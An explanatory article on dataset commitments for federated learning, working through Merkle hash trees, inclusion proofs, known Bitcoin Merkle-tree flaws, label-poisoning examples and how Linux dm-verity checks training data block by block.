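# Dataset Commitments in Federated Learning with Hash Trees and Root Hashes

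## What is a dataset commitment and why would federated learning need one?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold and do not want to share. Each organisation trains the model on its own premises and sends only the updated model to a central party, which merges the results. Hospitals use this method for diagnostic models because patient records can stay where they are. The drawback is that nobody outside a hospital can see what data it used for training.

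A dataset commitment, which is a partial remedy, is a short string that an organisation computes from its dataset and publishes before training starts. The string does not reveal the data, but it prevents the organisation from later passing off a different dataset as the original. In *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) judged checks on training data feasible but found few systems that use them.

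### One round among four hospitals

Suppose four hospitals, A, B, C and D, want a model that finds tumours in chest scans. The hospitals are the data providers. A university is the model provider because it runs the server that merges their work. Everyone starts from the same model, which we can treat here as a long list of numbers called weights.

In each round, the university sends the current model to all four hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans in small batches. For each batch, the hospital calculates which direction to move every weight to reduce the model's errors (the gradient) and moves the weights a little that way. It then returns a local update, either the full set of new weights or the difference from the old ones. The university averages the four updates to get the shared model for the next round. The rounds continue until the model stops improving or they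 reach the agreed number.

Even the averaging depends on trust. A common rule gives more weight to a hospital with more scans, but the university has to trust the hospital's count. Nakamura (2026) used an unweighted average for this reason in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that the public already has to trust one developer's account of how an ordinary model was trained, and has to trust every data provider as well when the model is federated.

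### Why an update does not identify its data

The university cannot tell from Hospital B's update which scans went into it, as a toy model shows. Suppose the model predicts a value y by multiplying an input x by a single weight w, and training minimises half the squared error. The gradient for one record is then (w·x − y)·x. With w = 1, a record with x = 1 and y = 3 gives (1 − 3)·1 = −2, and a record with x = 2 and y = 3 gives (2 − 3)·2 = −2. Both records, and any other with y = x + 2/x, change the weight by the same amount, so someone who sees only the new weight cannot tell which record was used.

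Such coincidences are much harder to arrange in real models, which can have millions of weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gave a condition under which they remain possible. A dataset can stand in for a whole class of other datasets if it is so varied that, for every model state and every record in question, it contains some record with nearly the same effect. Such a dataset could be difficult to build, as the paper acknowledges.

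Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, examined the attacks that grew out of this idea and found them weak. A forged batch has to reproduce a recorded training step, but the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding noise between two honest runs. In theory, infinitely many batches of arbitrary real numbers may share one gradient, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one that consists of legitimate images, with pixel values between 0 and 255, may be computationally infeasible.

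That result helps the four hospitals less than it seems to, because the verifier in those experiments catches a forgery by rerunning the training step on the batch in question, which the university does not have. Hospital B can also cheat without forging anything. It can skip the training and return the model unchanged or filled with random numbers, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes. Nakamura lists a subtler trick, in which the cheat subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and submits the difference as its own work. Participants who do this are called free-riders, and the legal contracts between organisations provide no technical check that anyone trained. Some systems also use secure aggregation, in which each hospital adds a mask to its update and the masks cancel in the sum, so the university never sees B's update by itself.

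Regulators want more than this. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover the governance of training data, start to apply on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. A hospital consortium will need some evidence by then, but no party sees the whole process, as George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) observe in *PoCoFL*, which also uses such a consortium as its example. The server cannot inspect the data, and the hospitals cannot watch the server combine their updates.

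### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a far better fingerprint of a dataset than an update is. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, typically 256 bits. Some inputs must share an output, since there are more possible datasets than outputs, but the function is secure because finding two such inputs is infeasible. In the toy model above, by contrast, simple algebra produced any number of colliding records.

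To commit to its dataset D, Hospital B draws a long random value r, called the salt, and publishes the commitment c = H(r, D), the hash of the salt and the dataset together. Without the salt, anyone could test a guess about the dataset's contents by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the published hash. To open the commitment, B reveals r and D, and a checker recomputes the hash and compares it with c.

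The commitment is binding if B cannot open it to two different datasets, which protects the auditor and the other hospitals against B. The hash function makes this commitment binding, because a second dataset that fits c would be a collision. The commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about D to someone who does not know r, which protects B's patients against everyone else. Both properties assume that opponents have realistic computing power and that B publishes c somewhere it cannot quietly edit later, such as an append-only log.

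Revealing the whole dataset would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so practical designs use a root hash. To compute one, the hospital hashes every piece of its dataset, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. This root hash commits the hospital to the entire dataset, yet a checker can test one piece against it without seeing the others.

### Fixed, used and good

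Suppose Hospital B has committed to 10,000 scans. An auditor might want to know whether the data is fixed, so that B cannot swap in other scans along the way. The auditor might also want to know whether the data was used, meaning that B's updates come from training on those scans, and whether it is good, meaning real, correctly labelled and representative of the patients.

A commitment by itself provides only a narrow kind of fixity. B can still edit the files on its disk, but it cannot make the edited files match c. The commitment also does not stop B from training on only 2,000 of the scans to save money. Guo and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a data provider promises to train on a set of patient data but trains on only part of it. The commitment remains valid because it has no connection to the update.

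VPFL, a published system, gives data owners evidence that their records were in the committed dataset before training began. As Rizzini and colleagues point out, this makes storage auditable but doesn't prove that anyone trained on the records.

Closing that gap would still not guarantee the quality of the data. George and colleagues note that a participant proves a property of the data it committed to, not that this data is genuine or representative. They suggest that a consortium register each member's commitment when the member joins, so that all later proofs refer to the registered data, and that digital signatures could help with authenticity. *OPFL* (2026), a scheme for verifying local training, also does not cover a participant that faithfully runs the agreed computation on malicious data.

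Not every paper separates these questions. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names "fake or low-quality data" as a problem and proposes a commitment plus a proof that the participant trained on the committed data. This catches a hospital that swaps its scans, but not one that commits to bad scans and then trains on them as promised.

### Four claims, and how many systems support them

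Rizzini and colleagues sort the evidence a data provider can give into four claims. Each claim refers to a public handle for the dataset, such as a commitment. The table applies the claims to Hospital B and gives the survey's figures for 13 systems.

| Claim | What the evidence establishes | Systems out of 13 | Ease of implementation out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | B's submission belongs to a dataset that matches the handle B published earlier | 2 | 4 |
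| Local training correctness | B computed the update from the current shared model, by the agreed procedure, on data that matches the handle | 6 | 1 |
| Update admissibility | The update respects agreed limits, for example on its size | 5 | 3 |
| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round and is not a copy from an earlier one | 1 | 5 |

Data binding alone does not constrain the numbers B submits. With a proof of training correctness, B shows that it ran the agreed procedure on some dataset that matches the handle. But if nobody fixed the handle beforehand, B can pick a new dataset every round, compute a new handle for it and deliver a valid proof each time. An auditor needs both claims to verify that the update came from the agreed procedure on the registered dataset.

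Admissibility cannot replace either of them, because B can always draw a random list of numbers within the limits. Uniqueness links evidence to a round and can be combined with any of the other claims.

The survey's adoption figures cover only systems with a central server that rely on trusted hardware or on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. They therefore don't represent all of federated learning. The ease scores are the authors' qualitative estimates. The count of two also seems inconsistent with another table in the survey, which lists three systems with verifiable data usage: VPFL, VerifiableFL and a design by Li and colleagues. Either count is far below the 10 systems that verify the model provider's averaging.

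The overhead of data binding does not seem to be the obstacle. Rizzini and colleagues reduce data binding to one commitment at the start and a few openings per round. In their figures for VerifiableFL, which attests each training step on protected hardware, data binding took a data provider about 0.62 seconds a round and training correctness about 866 seconds, after a set-up of 257 seconds.

They give three reasons why verification of data and training lags behind. Proving that a full training run was done correctly takes a lot of computation, so designers either use toy models or move most of the computation outside the part they can verify. Several proposals check only a proxy, such as the accuracy of the finished update, instead of the training itself. The full version of VerifiableFL, the most complete architecture, needs hardware that nobody sells yet.

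These reasons explain the state of training verification well, but they explain less well why data binding has been neglected, since a commitment needs neither a proof of training nor new hardware. The dependence between the claims may be the better explanation. A designer who has no practical way to link the update to the data gains little from fixing the data, because the auditor still cannot connect the dataset to the model.

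### Who might deviate

How useful a commitment is depends on the participant who makes it. Four types of participant matter here, and one participant can belong to more than one type.

A careless participant can damage the shared model without meaning to. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital annotations in which experts disagree about the outline of a structure, miss a structure, add one that is not there or confuse two classes. Nobody can inspect the labels centrally, so a hospital's poor labels may be noticed only when the shared model gets worse, and by then the errors may have spread to hospitals with clean data. People also make mistakes with software, such as forgetting to switch on a preprocessing step. George and colleagues treat negligence, faults, break-ins and malice alike because, they argue,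 the reason for a deviation does not matter. It makes no difference to a commitment either, since a hash of mislabelled scans is as valid as any other.

A participant who is malicious from the start prepares bad data before committing to it, or never intends to train at all. If that data never changes, it passes every check against the commitment. Guo and colleagues therefore say that their system does not try to detect poisoning done before training.

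An adaptive participant chooses its data or updates in response to what it sees during training. For example, it might behave well for some rounds and then alter its dataset to bias the final model. Nakamura describes a lazier version, the dynamic free-rider, who trains honestly at first and later stops, perhaps because budgets shrink or a partner becomes a competitor. Data binding is most useful against a participant who changes its dataset, provided that someone checks the data against the commitment in every round. This check can't detect a free-rider who keeps the same dataset but stops training, which only evidence of training can reveal.

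Participants may collude, and the model provider may be one of them. Papers differ widely in how much collusion they allow for. Guo and colleagues let any set of participants collude. George and colleagues consider malicious data providers and a malicious server separately and, unless they state otherwise, assume that the two do not collude. Nakamura assumes an honest server and fewer free-riders than honest participants. A single attacker can also enrol under many names and act as several colluding participants. None of the systems in the survey by Rizzini and colleagues fully solves that problem, though it is less serious for four hospitals that know each other than for a federation that anyone may join.

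## How does a hash tree turn a dataset into one root hash?

A single hash of the whole dataset, or flat hash, commits Hospital B to its data as firmly as a hash tree does, but checking one scan against it requires all the other scans. B could instead publish a separate hash for every scan, so that a checker could test one scan alone, but the list for a million scans would take up 32 megabytes. With a hash tree, the commitment is 32 bytes long, and B can prove that a scan is in the committed dataset with a few hundred bytes of evidence.

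Ralph Merkle invented the hash tree in the 1970s to solve a problem with digital signatures. The signature scheme he started from used up a key with every message, so a receiver had to store an authentic copy of a long list of keys in advance. The patent *Method of providing digital signatures*, filed in 1979, replaces the list with a single 100-bit root. It also claims the method for checking one item in any list, which is what a dataset commitment needs. *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1988), the paper most authors cite for hash trees, describes a system in which signature size grows only logarithmically with the number of messages.

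### Building the tree

B first puts its records in a fixed order, for example by scan number, and writes each record in an exact byte format. Both choices affect the root. If one program stores a label as "1" and another as "1.0", they get different hashes for the same data. Two copies of an image with different compression also have different hashes.

The format must also allow only one reading of the bytes. Papers often show a record as its fields joined end to end, which is ambiguous if implemented literally. Scan 11 with label 0 and scan 1 with label 10 both become "110". B can prevent this by giving every field a fixed width or by writing each field's length before it.

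Next, B hashes each record into a leaf and then hashes the leaves together in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for this. Their document, also known as RFC 9162, is an experimental internet specification for public logs of website certificates, but the tree works for any list. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, let d be a record, and let ‖ mean joining two byte strings. Then:

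leaf = H(0x00 ‖ d)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark the input as belonging to a leaf or an inner node, respectively. Some trees without these bytes have had serious flaws.

The number of records, n, is rarely a power of two, so some nodes have no partner. Laurie and colleagues handle this by splitting the list after the first k records, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. B builds a tree for each part by the same rule and hashes the two roots together, so the shape of the tree depends only on n. For example, seven records split into four and three, and the three split into two and one.

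Finally, B publishes the root, n, and a description of the format. Building the tree takes n leaf hashes and n − 1 inner hashes. For large records such as scans, nearly all the work is reading and hashing the data once, which a flat hash would also require.

### Eight records and one changed label

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function with two-digit outputs. Each record has a number i, an image code p that stands in for the pixels, and a label y, which is 1 for a tumour and 0 for none. Each record's leaf hash is the last two digits of i + 3p + 41y. Each parent's hash is the last two digits of 3 × left child + 7 × right child + 1.

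| Record i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image code p | 12 | 45 | 33 | 76 | 28 | 90 | 64 | 17 |
| Label y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaf | 37 | 78 | 02 | 32 | 30 | 76 | 40 | 59 |

The root of these eight records is 33. Suppose B publishes this root and later changes the label of record 6 from "no tumour" to "tumour". The arrows in the tree mark every value that changes.

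```
                            33→60
            92                              08→69
    58              31              23→10           34
37      78      02      32      30      76→17   40      59
```

The new label changes the leaf from 76 to 17. Its parent changes from 23 (the last two digits of 3 × 30 + 7 × 76 + 1 = 623) to 10 (from 3 × 30 + 7 × 17 + 1 = 210). The next node up changes from 08 to 69, and the root from 33 to 60. The rest of the tree stays the same, so B would have to recompute only four values, or at most 21 in a tree of a million records.

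Someone who holds both trees can also find the edit quickly. The roots differ but the hashes of the left halves match, so the change lies in records 5 to 8. Two more comparisons lead to record 6. With only a flat hash of each version, they could tell only that something in the dataset had changed.

### Proving that one record belongs to the dataset

Suppose an auditor knows the original root, 33, and wants to check record 6. B sends the record and its inclusion proof, which consists of three sibling hashes: 30 for record 5, 34 for records 7 and 8, and 92 for records 1 to 4.

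The auditor computes the leaf from the record and gets 76. With 30 on the left, the parent is 23. With 34 on the right, the next node is 08. With 92 on the left, the result is 33, which matches the published root. If B had sent the record with the changed label, the same steps would have given 17, 10, 69 and 60, and the check would have failed.

The record's position determines which side each sibling goes on. Positions count from zero, so record 6 is at position 5, or 101 in binary. Read from the right, each 1 puts the sibling on the left and each 0 puts it on the right. This rule works for a full tree like this one, and Laurie and colleagues give a version that also handles uneven trees. The auditor therefore learns both that the record belongs to the dataset and that it is number 6.

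Merkle's patent also uses eight items to explain the check, but starts at the root and works down. In the first version, the sender transmits both children at every level. The patent then points out that half of these values are redundant because the receiver computes them anyway.

An inclusion proof contains one sibling hash for each level of the tree, so it grows by one hash whenever the dataset doubles. A million records fit into 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Their proofs need at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus the record and its position. Under the splitting rule of Laurie and colleagues, 983,040 of the million records need all 20 hashes, while the last 64 need only 12.

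The checker has to see the record, so in a hospital consortium it must be either a person with permission to view the scan or a protected program that runs on B's premises. The sibling hashes can also leak information if an outsider can guess the neighbouring record, so B should mix a salt into every leaf.

A flat hash is good enough when the checker reads the entire dataset anyway. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) proposes a training pipeline in which the trainer recomputes the root before loading any data and aborts if it differs from the signed one. A flat hash would catch the same changes. A tree is worth using when someone wants to check single records later, or to check data piece by piece as the training program reads it.

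### Why two datasets cannot share a root

The toy function is useless for security. If B replaces record 6 with image code 43 and the label "tumour", the sum is 6 + 129 + 41 = 176, so the leaf is 76 again and the forged record passes with the original inclusion proof.

A good hash function protects the leaves, and the following argument shows that B can't exploit how the tree combines its other hashes either. Suppose B has two different datasets, D and E, with the same root and the same number of records in the same format. They must differ in at least one record, say record j.

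Both trees have the same shape, so the path from the root to leaf j passes through the same positions in both. B starts at the root, where the two hashes match, and compares the inputs that produced them. If the inputs differ, B has found a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. If the inputs are equal, the left children match and so do the right children, because each child is 32 bytes long and the input can be split in only one way. The next node on the path to leaf j therefore has the same hash in both trees.

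We repeat the comparison at that node and at each node below it on the path to leaf j. If we find no collision before leaf j, the two hashes there still agree. But they are the hashes of record j of D and record j of E, which differ, so this is a collision.

Anyone who found two different datasets with the same root could thus find a collision in the hash function with at most 21 comparisons for a million records. For SHA-256, a generic search for a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations. This argument is why the whole tree can be treated as a single collision-resistant hash function with n inputs, as the cryptography blog Decentralized Thoughts (2020) suggests.

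The same reasoning applies to inclusion proofs. If B could produce valid proofs for two different records at position j, both chains of hashes would end at the same root. Following them down from the root would again lead to a node where two different inputs have the same hash. The auditor must check that each proof has the right position and number of steps, but doesn't need to see the rest of the dataset.

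Binding means that B can open each position to at most one record, but B may have no record there. It could publish 32 random bytes as its root, or build a tree in which half the leaves are random values for scans it never had. Nobody would notice until a checker asked for one of the missing records, so a commitment gives little assurance if B never has to open any of it.

### What the argument depends on

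The records need an unambiguous format, because two different datasets that produce the same bytes, as in the example of scans 1 and 11, produce the same root even without a hash collision.

The trees also need the same shape. Otherwise, the paths in D and E will not line up, and one might reach a leaf where the other reaches an inner node. B can publish the number of records along with the root, so that the checker knows the shape and can reject anything that does not fit. The prefixes are a separate safeguard. The hash input at that point would begin with 0x00 in one tree and 0x01 in the other, so equal hashes would be a collision. Laurie and colleagues require the prefixes for this reason.

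Either safeguard is enough to distinguish two complete datasets, provided that the rule for uneven trees is sound. It is still sensible to use both, because the prefixes protect a checker who forgets to verify the length of a proof, and a checker picking records at random has to know how many there are.

### When an inner node can pass for a record

Without prefixes, B can reinterpret its tree. Suppose the dataset has four records with leaves L1, L2, L3 and L4. The parent of the first two leaves is H(L1 ‖ L2), which is also the leaf B would get from the 64-byte record L1 ‖ L2. B can therefore claim that its dataset always had only two records, L1 ‖ L2 and L3 ‖ L4, and the root will match.

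This would hardly work for chest scans, since a 64-byte string is not a plausible image. Tables are more vulnerable. For example, a row of 16 four-byte numbers is 64 bytes long, so if the format allows any numbers, any 64-byte string is a valid row.

B can also use the trick in reverse. It prepares two records, a and b, and inserts the 64 bytes H(a) ‖ H(b) into its table as if they were a normal row, which the training program reads as noise. If an auditor later asks whether record a is in the dataset, B presents that row as an inner node and produces a valid inclusion proof for a. An auditor who does not check the proof's length will accept it, even though no training program ever read a as a record.

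Bitcoin has this flaw because the leaves of its hash trees are hashes of transactions, the inner nodes are hashes of 64 bytes, and a transaction can be 64 bytes long. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin’s Merkle Root Construction* (2019) shows that an attacker needs only about 2²² attempts, a trivial amount of computing, to make two transaction hashes look like one transaction. The resulting transaction is invalid, but versions 0.13.0 to 0.13.2 of the Bitcoin software would record the whole block as invalid and then refuse the genuine block.

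The attack in the other direction takes more computation. The attacker creates a valid 64-byte transaction whose second half is the hash of a fake transaction, then uses an inclusion proof to convince a simple payment program that the fake is in the block. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* estimates that this takes 81 bits of work, meaning 2⁸¹ attempts, plus 40 bits to prepare the funds. It also cites other researchers' estimates of 72 and 60 bits. All of these are far below the 128 bits that a real collision would require.

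Such payment programs are vulnerable because they do not have the block's transaction count, so they cannot check how long a proof should be. Programs that download the full block are safer. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* explains that the block comes with a transaction count, which determines the tree's shape, so a tree with extra nodes at the bottom does not match.

Designs for federated learning do not always spell out these safeguards. *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang and Muhr, 2021) places a trusted monitor on each data provider's machine that correctly stores both the root and the number of records. But its pseudocode for checking a proof neither uses prefixes nor compares the proof's length with the number of records, so an implementer would have to add at least one of these.

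### When a dataset can grow without changing its root

Bitcoin's other flaw comes from its rule for odd numbers of nodes. If a node has no partner, the software hashes it together with a copy of itself, so the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root. Voight (2012) made this public in *Full Disclosure*, and the flaw is catalogued as CVE-2012-2459.

This can also happen higher in the tree. With six transactions, the lower levels pair up normally, but the node above transactions 5 and 6 has no partner, so it is paired with a copy of itself. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 therefore has the same root as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6. Voight notes that this works for any length that is not a power of two, and that an attacker can only repeat items, not insert new ones.

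An attacker could take a valid Bitcoin block, repeat a transaction and send the result to other participants, who would reject it as invalid. They would then ignore the genuine block too, because both blocks had the same hash. The developers fixed the problem by making the software reject blocks with duplicates before storing them, and Voight waited to publish until at least 80% of the network was protected. But according to Bitcoin Optech, a variant returned to the software in 2016, and developers found and fixed another in 2023.

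In federated learning, the same rule would let a hospital overstate the size of its dataset. Hospital B's root for 10,000 scans would also be the root for a list of 16,384 scans, 6,384 of them repeats. If the university weights each hospital by its number of scans, B could claim 64% more data than it has, and every inclusion proof would pass, including those for the repeats.

Prefixes do not help here, because the copies are genuine leaves or inner nodes. The splitting rule of Laurie and colleagues prevents the problem because it never copies a node. With three records, the third leaf becomes the root's right child unchanged. With four, the right child is the hash of the third and fourth leaves together, even if those leaves are identical, so the two roots differ.

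B can still copy scans before it builds the tree. A sound construction cannot prevent this, but it commits B to the copies, and a checker who sees both records can notice that they are the same.

### Labels and metadata belong in the leaf

A root hash protects only the data that went into the leaves. A hospital might naturally hash its image files and forget the table of labels, and Dahme's experiments show how much damage that could do.

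Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings and then relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars. Averaged over three runs, the network mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks make up only about 3% of the data. The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the dataset but roughly a quarter of the 182 truck recordings available for training, so the attack's success is less surprising than the small percentage suggests. Dahme tested only this one network.

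This attack changed neither the audio files nor the spectrograms, the picture-like files that Dahme computed from the audio for training. A hash tree over either set of files would have had the same root before and after the attack. Only a hash that covers the labels can detect the change. Dahme's overview of defences lists hashes of the spectrogram files as a way to detect changed labels, but those hashes cannot do so if the files stay the same.

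Dahme's proposed leaf does cover them:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the audio file ‖ hash of the feature file)

Here the feature file is the spectrogram. Each part prevents a different substitution. The identifier and the label tie the recording to its class. The audio hash commits to the original recording, and the feature hash commits to the spectrogram the network takes as input. In a second attack, Dahme stamped a small white square onto some of the spectrograms. This left the original audio files unchanged, so the feature hash is the part that would reveal the attack.

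The formula has no prefix, but its input can't be confused with that of an inner node, which is 64 bytes long. The formula's input is always longer because it puts an identifier and a label before two file hashes that already total 64 bytes. As printed, the formula doesn't show where the identifier ends and the label begins, so one of them would need a fixed width.

Using file hashes instead of the files also lets B prove the label of one recording without sharing the audio. B reveals the identifier, the label and the two file hashes, and a checker recomputes the leaf from them. In a hospital, an auditor could check a diagnosis label in this way without seeing the scan, but would have to trust B that the label fits the image.

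In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) make each leaf a hash of a training example, its label, and metadata that record its source, its licence and a hash identifying the preprocessing. A company could then prove that every example in a training batch was listed under an approved licence in the committed dataset. The proof establishes what the company declared before training, but the declaration may still be false.

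Anything that can change the result of training should generally be in a leaf or in a separate commitment. This includes the split between training and test data, which is easy to overlook. Dahme rates the files that define the split, along with the annotation tables, as highly exposed to label manipulation.

### Records, files or disk blocks

If every leaf is a record, an auditor can use an inclusion proof to check whether a particular scan with a particular label was in the dataset, which is the question an auditor is most likely to have. A checker can also pick a record at random and ask B to train on it, as Zhang and Muhr do. In their design, a medical authority signs each record, and the trusted monitor verifies the signatures before accepting the records. Each round, the monitor draws a random record number, and the data provider has to return that record's leaf with an inclusion proof.

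Zhang and Muhr also build a small tree inside each record, with the individual features and labels as leaves. The authority signs the root of this tree, so a checker can verify one measurement of one patient without receiving the others. This requires much more hashing, since a record with a thousand features needs about two thousand hashes instead of one.

Files are more convenient, because B can hash what is already on its disk without defining a record format. This works well if each file contains one scan and its label. If all labels are in a single table, that table is one leaf, so a scan's proof does not cover its label, and B has to reveal the whole table to prove one label. If the table refers to scans by file name, each scan's leaf should also include that name. Otherwise B may be able to swap the labels of two scans by swapping their file names, without changing the contents of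 any file. Files that hold thousands of records have a similar drawback, because a checker needs the entire file to test one record.

Disk blocks are the most mechanical choice. B treats the disk as a sequence of fixed-size blocks, typically 4,096 bytes each, and hashes each block to make a leaf, as the Linux tool dm-verity does. The computer can then check any block when a program reads it, whatever data the block contains. The tree also covers labels, file names and directory structure if they are on the same disk.

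A single block is less useful to an auditor, though. A 500-kilobyte scan spans more than 120 blocks, and to prove that these blocks form scan number 6, B would also have to open the blocks where the file system records each file's location. Moving a file to another part of the disk changes the root even though the dataset is the same. Block trees therefore suit a machine that verifies its own reads during training, while record trees suit an outsider with questions about particular patients. B can use both by storing the root of the record tree on the disk that the block tree covers.

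## How are data blocks checked while training runs?

VerifiableFL, Guo and colleagues' system, checks its training data block by block with dm-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The training program opens its files as usual. Whenever it needs a block from the disk, the kernel first checks that block against the hash tree, and the read fails if even one bit differs from the committed data.

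dm-verity originated in Chromium OS, where it protects system files from tampering and the computer's owner wants the check to work. In federated learning, the computer's owner is Hospital B, which may want to bypass the check, so settings that hardly matter on a laptop can determine whether the commitment is worth anything.

### Packaging the dataset

B first copies its scans and labels onto a disk image, which contains a complete file system with folders and file names. The command-line tool veritysetup then hashes every block with a salt in front of it, builds the tree and prints the root hash, which B publishes as its commitment. B can store the tree on a separate disk or after the data on the same disk.

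The eight-record tree in the previous section joined its nodes in pairs. The dm-verity tree is much wider, because disks deliver whole blocks anyway and a block of 4,096 bytes has room for 128 SHA-256 hashes. Each parent is the hash of a whole block of child hashes. An example in the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page has 32,768 data blocks, or 128 MiB (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes):

| Level | Blocks | Hashes stored there | Data under each hash |
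|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 64 MiB |
| Middle | 2 | 256 | 512 KiB |
| Lowest | 256 | 32,768 | 4 KiB |

The tree takes up 256 + 2 + 1 = 259 blocks, which adds about 0.8% to the size of the data. The root hash is the hash of the salt and the top block. A binary tree for the same disk would need about twice the space, and a check would pass through 15 levels instead of three.

The wide tree requires larger proofs for outsiders. To prove a single block, B would have to send three hash blocks, or 12,288 bytes, whereas 15 sibling hashes take 480 bytes. This doesn't matter in dm-verity's usual use, because the machine that runs the check has the whole tree.

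B should publish the number of data blocks together with the root, because dm-verity has no prefixes to tell data blocks from hash blocks. Without that number, someone could present the 256 hash blocks on the lowest level as a 1 MiB dataset with the same root as the full 128 MiB disk. B would gain little from this, since a list of hashes would not open as a file system, but fixing the number of blocks prevents this substitution. The number needs a trustworthy source, because the kernel does not read or verify the header in which veritysetup stores it.

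### How the kernel checks a read

Before training, the kernel receives the root hash and the locations of the data and the tree. It sets up a read-only virtual disk, and the training program opens its files there. The setup takes almost no time because the kernel doesn't hash the dataset in advance.

Suppose the program opens a scan, part of which is in data block 20,000. Counting blocks and hashes from zero, the kernel proceeds as follows:

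1. It reads data block 20,000 from the disk but does not release it yet.
2. It hashes the salt and the top hash block and compares the result with the root hash. If they match, it takes hash 1 from the top block.
3. It hashes block 1 of the middle level, compares the result with the hash it has just taken, and takes hash 28 from this block.
4. It checks block 156 of the lowest level in the same way and takes hash 32, which is the expected hash of data block 20,000.
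5. It hashes the salt and data block 20,000. If the result equals the expected hash, the program gets the data.

The positions follow from the block number, as 20,000 = 1 × 16,384 + 28 × 128 + 32.

The kernel checks hashes from the root down, unlike an auditor with an inclusion proof, who works up from the leaf. This lets the kernel reuse earlier checks. The source file for this part of the kernel, *dm-verity-target.c* (Patocka, 2012), marks each hash block as verified once it has passed and does not check it again while it stays in memory. The expected hash of data block 20,001 is also in hash block 156, so the kernel only has to hash the new data block. If all hash blocks stay in memory, reading the entire disk takes 33,027 hash computations, 259 more than the number of data blocks.

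B also controls the disk that stores the hash tree. But it could not hide a changed label by rewriting the hashes there, because the top block would no longer match the root hash that the kernel received at the start.

After a mismatch, the kernel rereads the data block into a fresh buffer and hashes it again. If B has stored error-correction data, the kernel also tries to repair the block, and it accepts the repair only if the hash is right. Repair is useful for old disks, where a few damaged bits could otherwise end a training run that has already taken days. If the block still fails the check, the program gets an input/output error instead of the data.

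The training program has to treat this error as fatal. If its data loader skips unreadable files to keep a long run from crashing, B could damage the scans it wants to leave out, and the program would train on the rest while the root stayed the same. The option panic_on_corruption prevents this by crashing the whole system at the first corrupt block.

### Why one check at the start is not enough

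A simpler system would check the whole dataset once, before the first round, as Dahme's pipeline does. That suits a trainer who wants to detect tampering with stored files, but not a setting where the participant may be the one tampering. Training reads the files again after the check, often many times over hours or days, and B can replace them in the meantime.

B could swap the blocks without timing the swap carefully. The training program often runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk is software on B's server. That software could deliver the committed blocks during the check and different ones afterwards.

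The program needs to check the data only once if it keeps the checked bytes in memory that Hospital B cannot alter. Hospital B's 10,000 scans of 500 kilobytes each total 5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of most servers. If an archive is too large for memory, the program has to reread the data from disk and check it again each time.

With dm-verity, the kernel hashes the same copy that it passes to the program, so the data cannot change between the check and its use. Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways B might change its data after training has begun. If B edits the disk but keeps the existing tree, the next read of an edited block fails. If B builds a new tree for the edited data between two rounds, all reads succeed but the root is different. VerifiableFL records the root with every local training task, so an auditor can see that it changed.

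"Every read" here means every read from the disk. Linux keeps recently used data in spare memory, called the page cache, and serves later reads from there without hashing the data again. This is safe only if B can't write to that memory, but the administrator of an ordinary computer can. A similar problem arises if the program shrinks all scans once and saves the small versions to an ordinary disk for later rounds. B can then edit them freely, because dm-verity does not cover them.

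The kernel also never checks a block that nobody reads. With dm-verity alone, B can train on 2,000 scans and never cause an error, even if the other 8,000 are unreadable. A full check at the start would at least show that all 10,000 scans exist and match the commitment. A consortium could run that check before the first round and use dm-verity after that.

### Settings that weaken the check

With the option check_at_most_once, the kernel verifies a data block only the first time it reads it from the disk. The option is meant for devices with little memory or slow processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it detects only tampering that happened while the device was offline. In Patocka's code, the kernel keeps a list of the blocks that have passed and skips the comparison for them.

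Federated training reads the same data every round, so this option removes protection from the later reads, which B is most likely to exploit. B could leave its disk unchanged during the first round, until the kernel has checked every block, and then relabel some of the tumours. Once the old blocks have dropped out of the page cache, the program would read the new ones unchecked. The recorded root hash would stay the same, so an auditor would conclude that B used the original dataset throughout. Setting up the virtual disk again before each round would clear the kernel's list of checked blocks, but B could still change the data between two passes within a round.

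The option ignore_corruption is worse because the kernel logs a mismatch and then delivers the wrong data anyway. In Patocka's code, the kernel stops logging after 100 errors. A 500-kilobyte scan spans more than 120 blocks, so a single replaced scan can reach that limit. The virtual disk's status still changes from V for valid to C for corruption, but that helps only a person or program that can see it.

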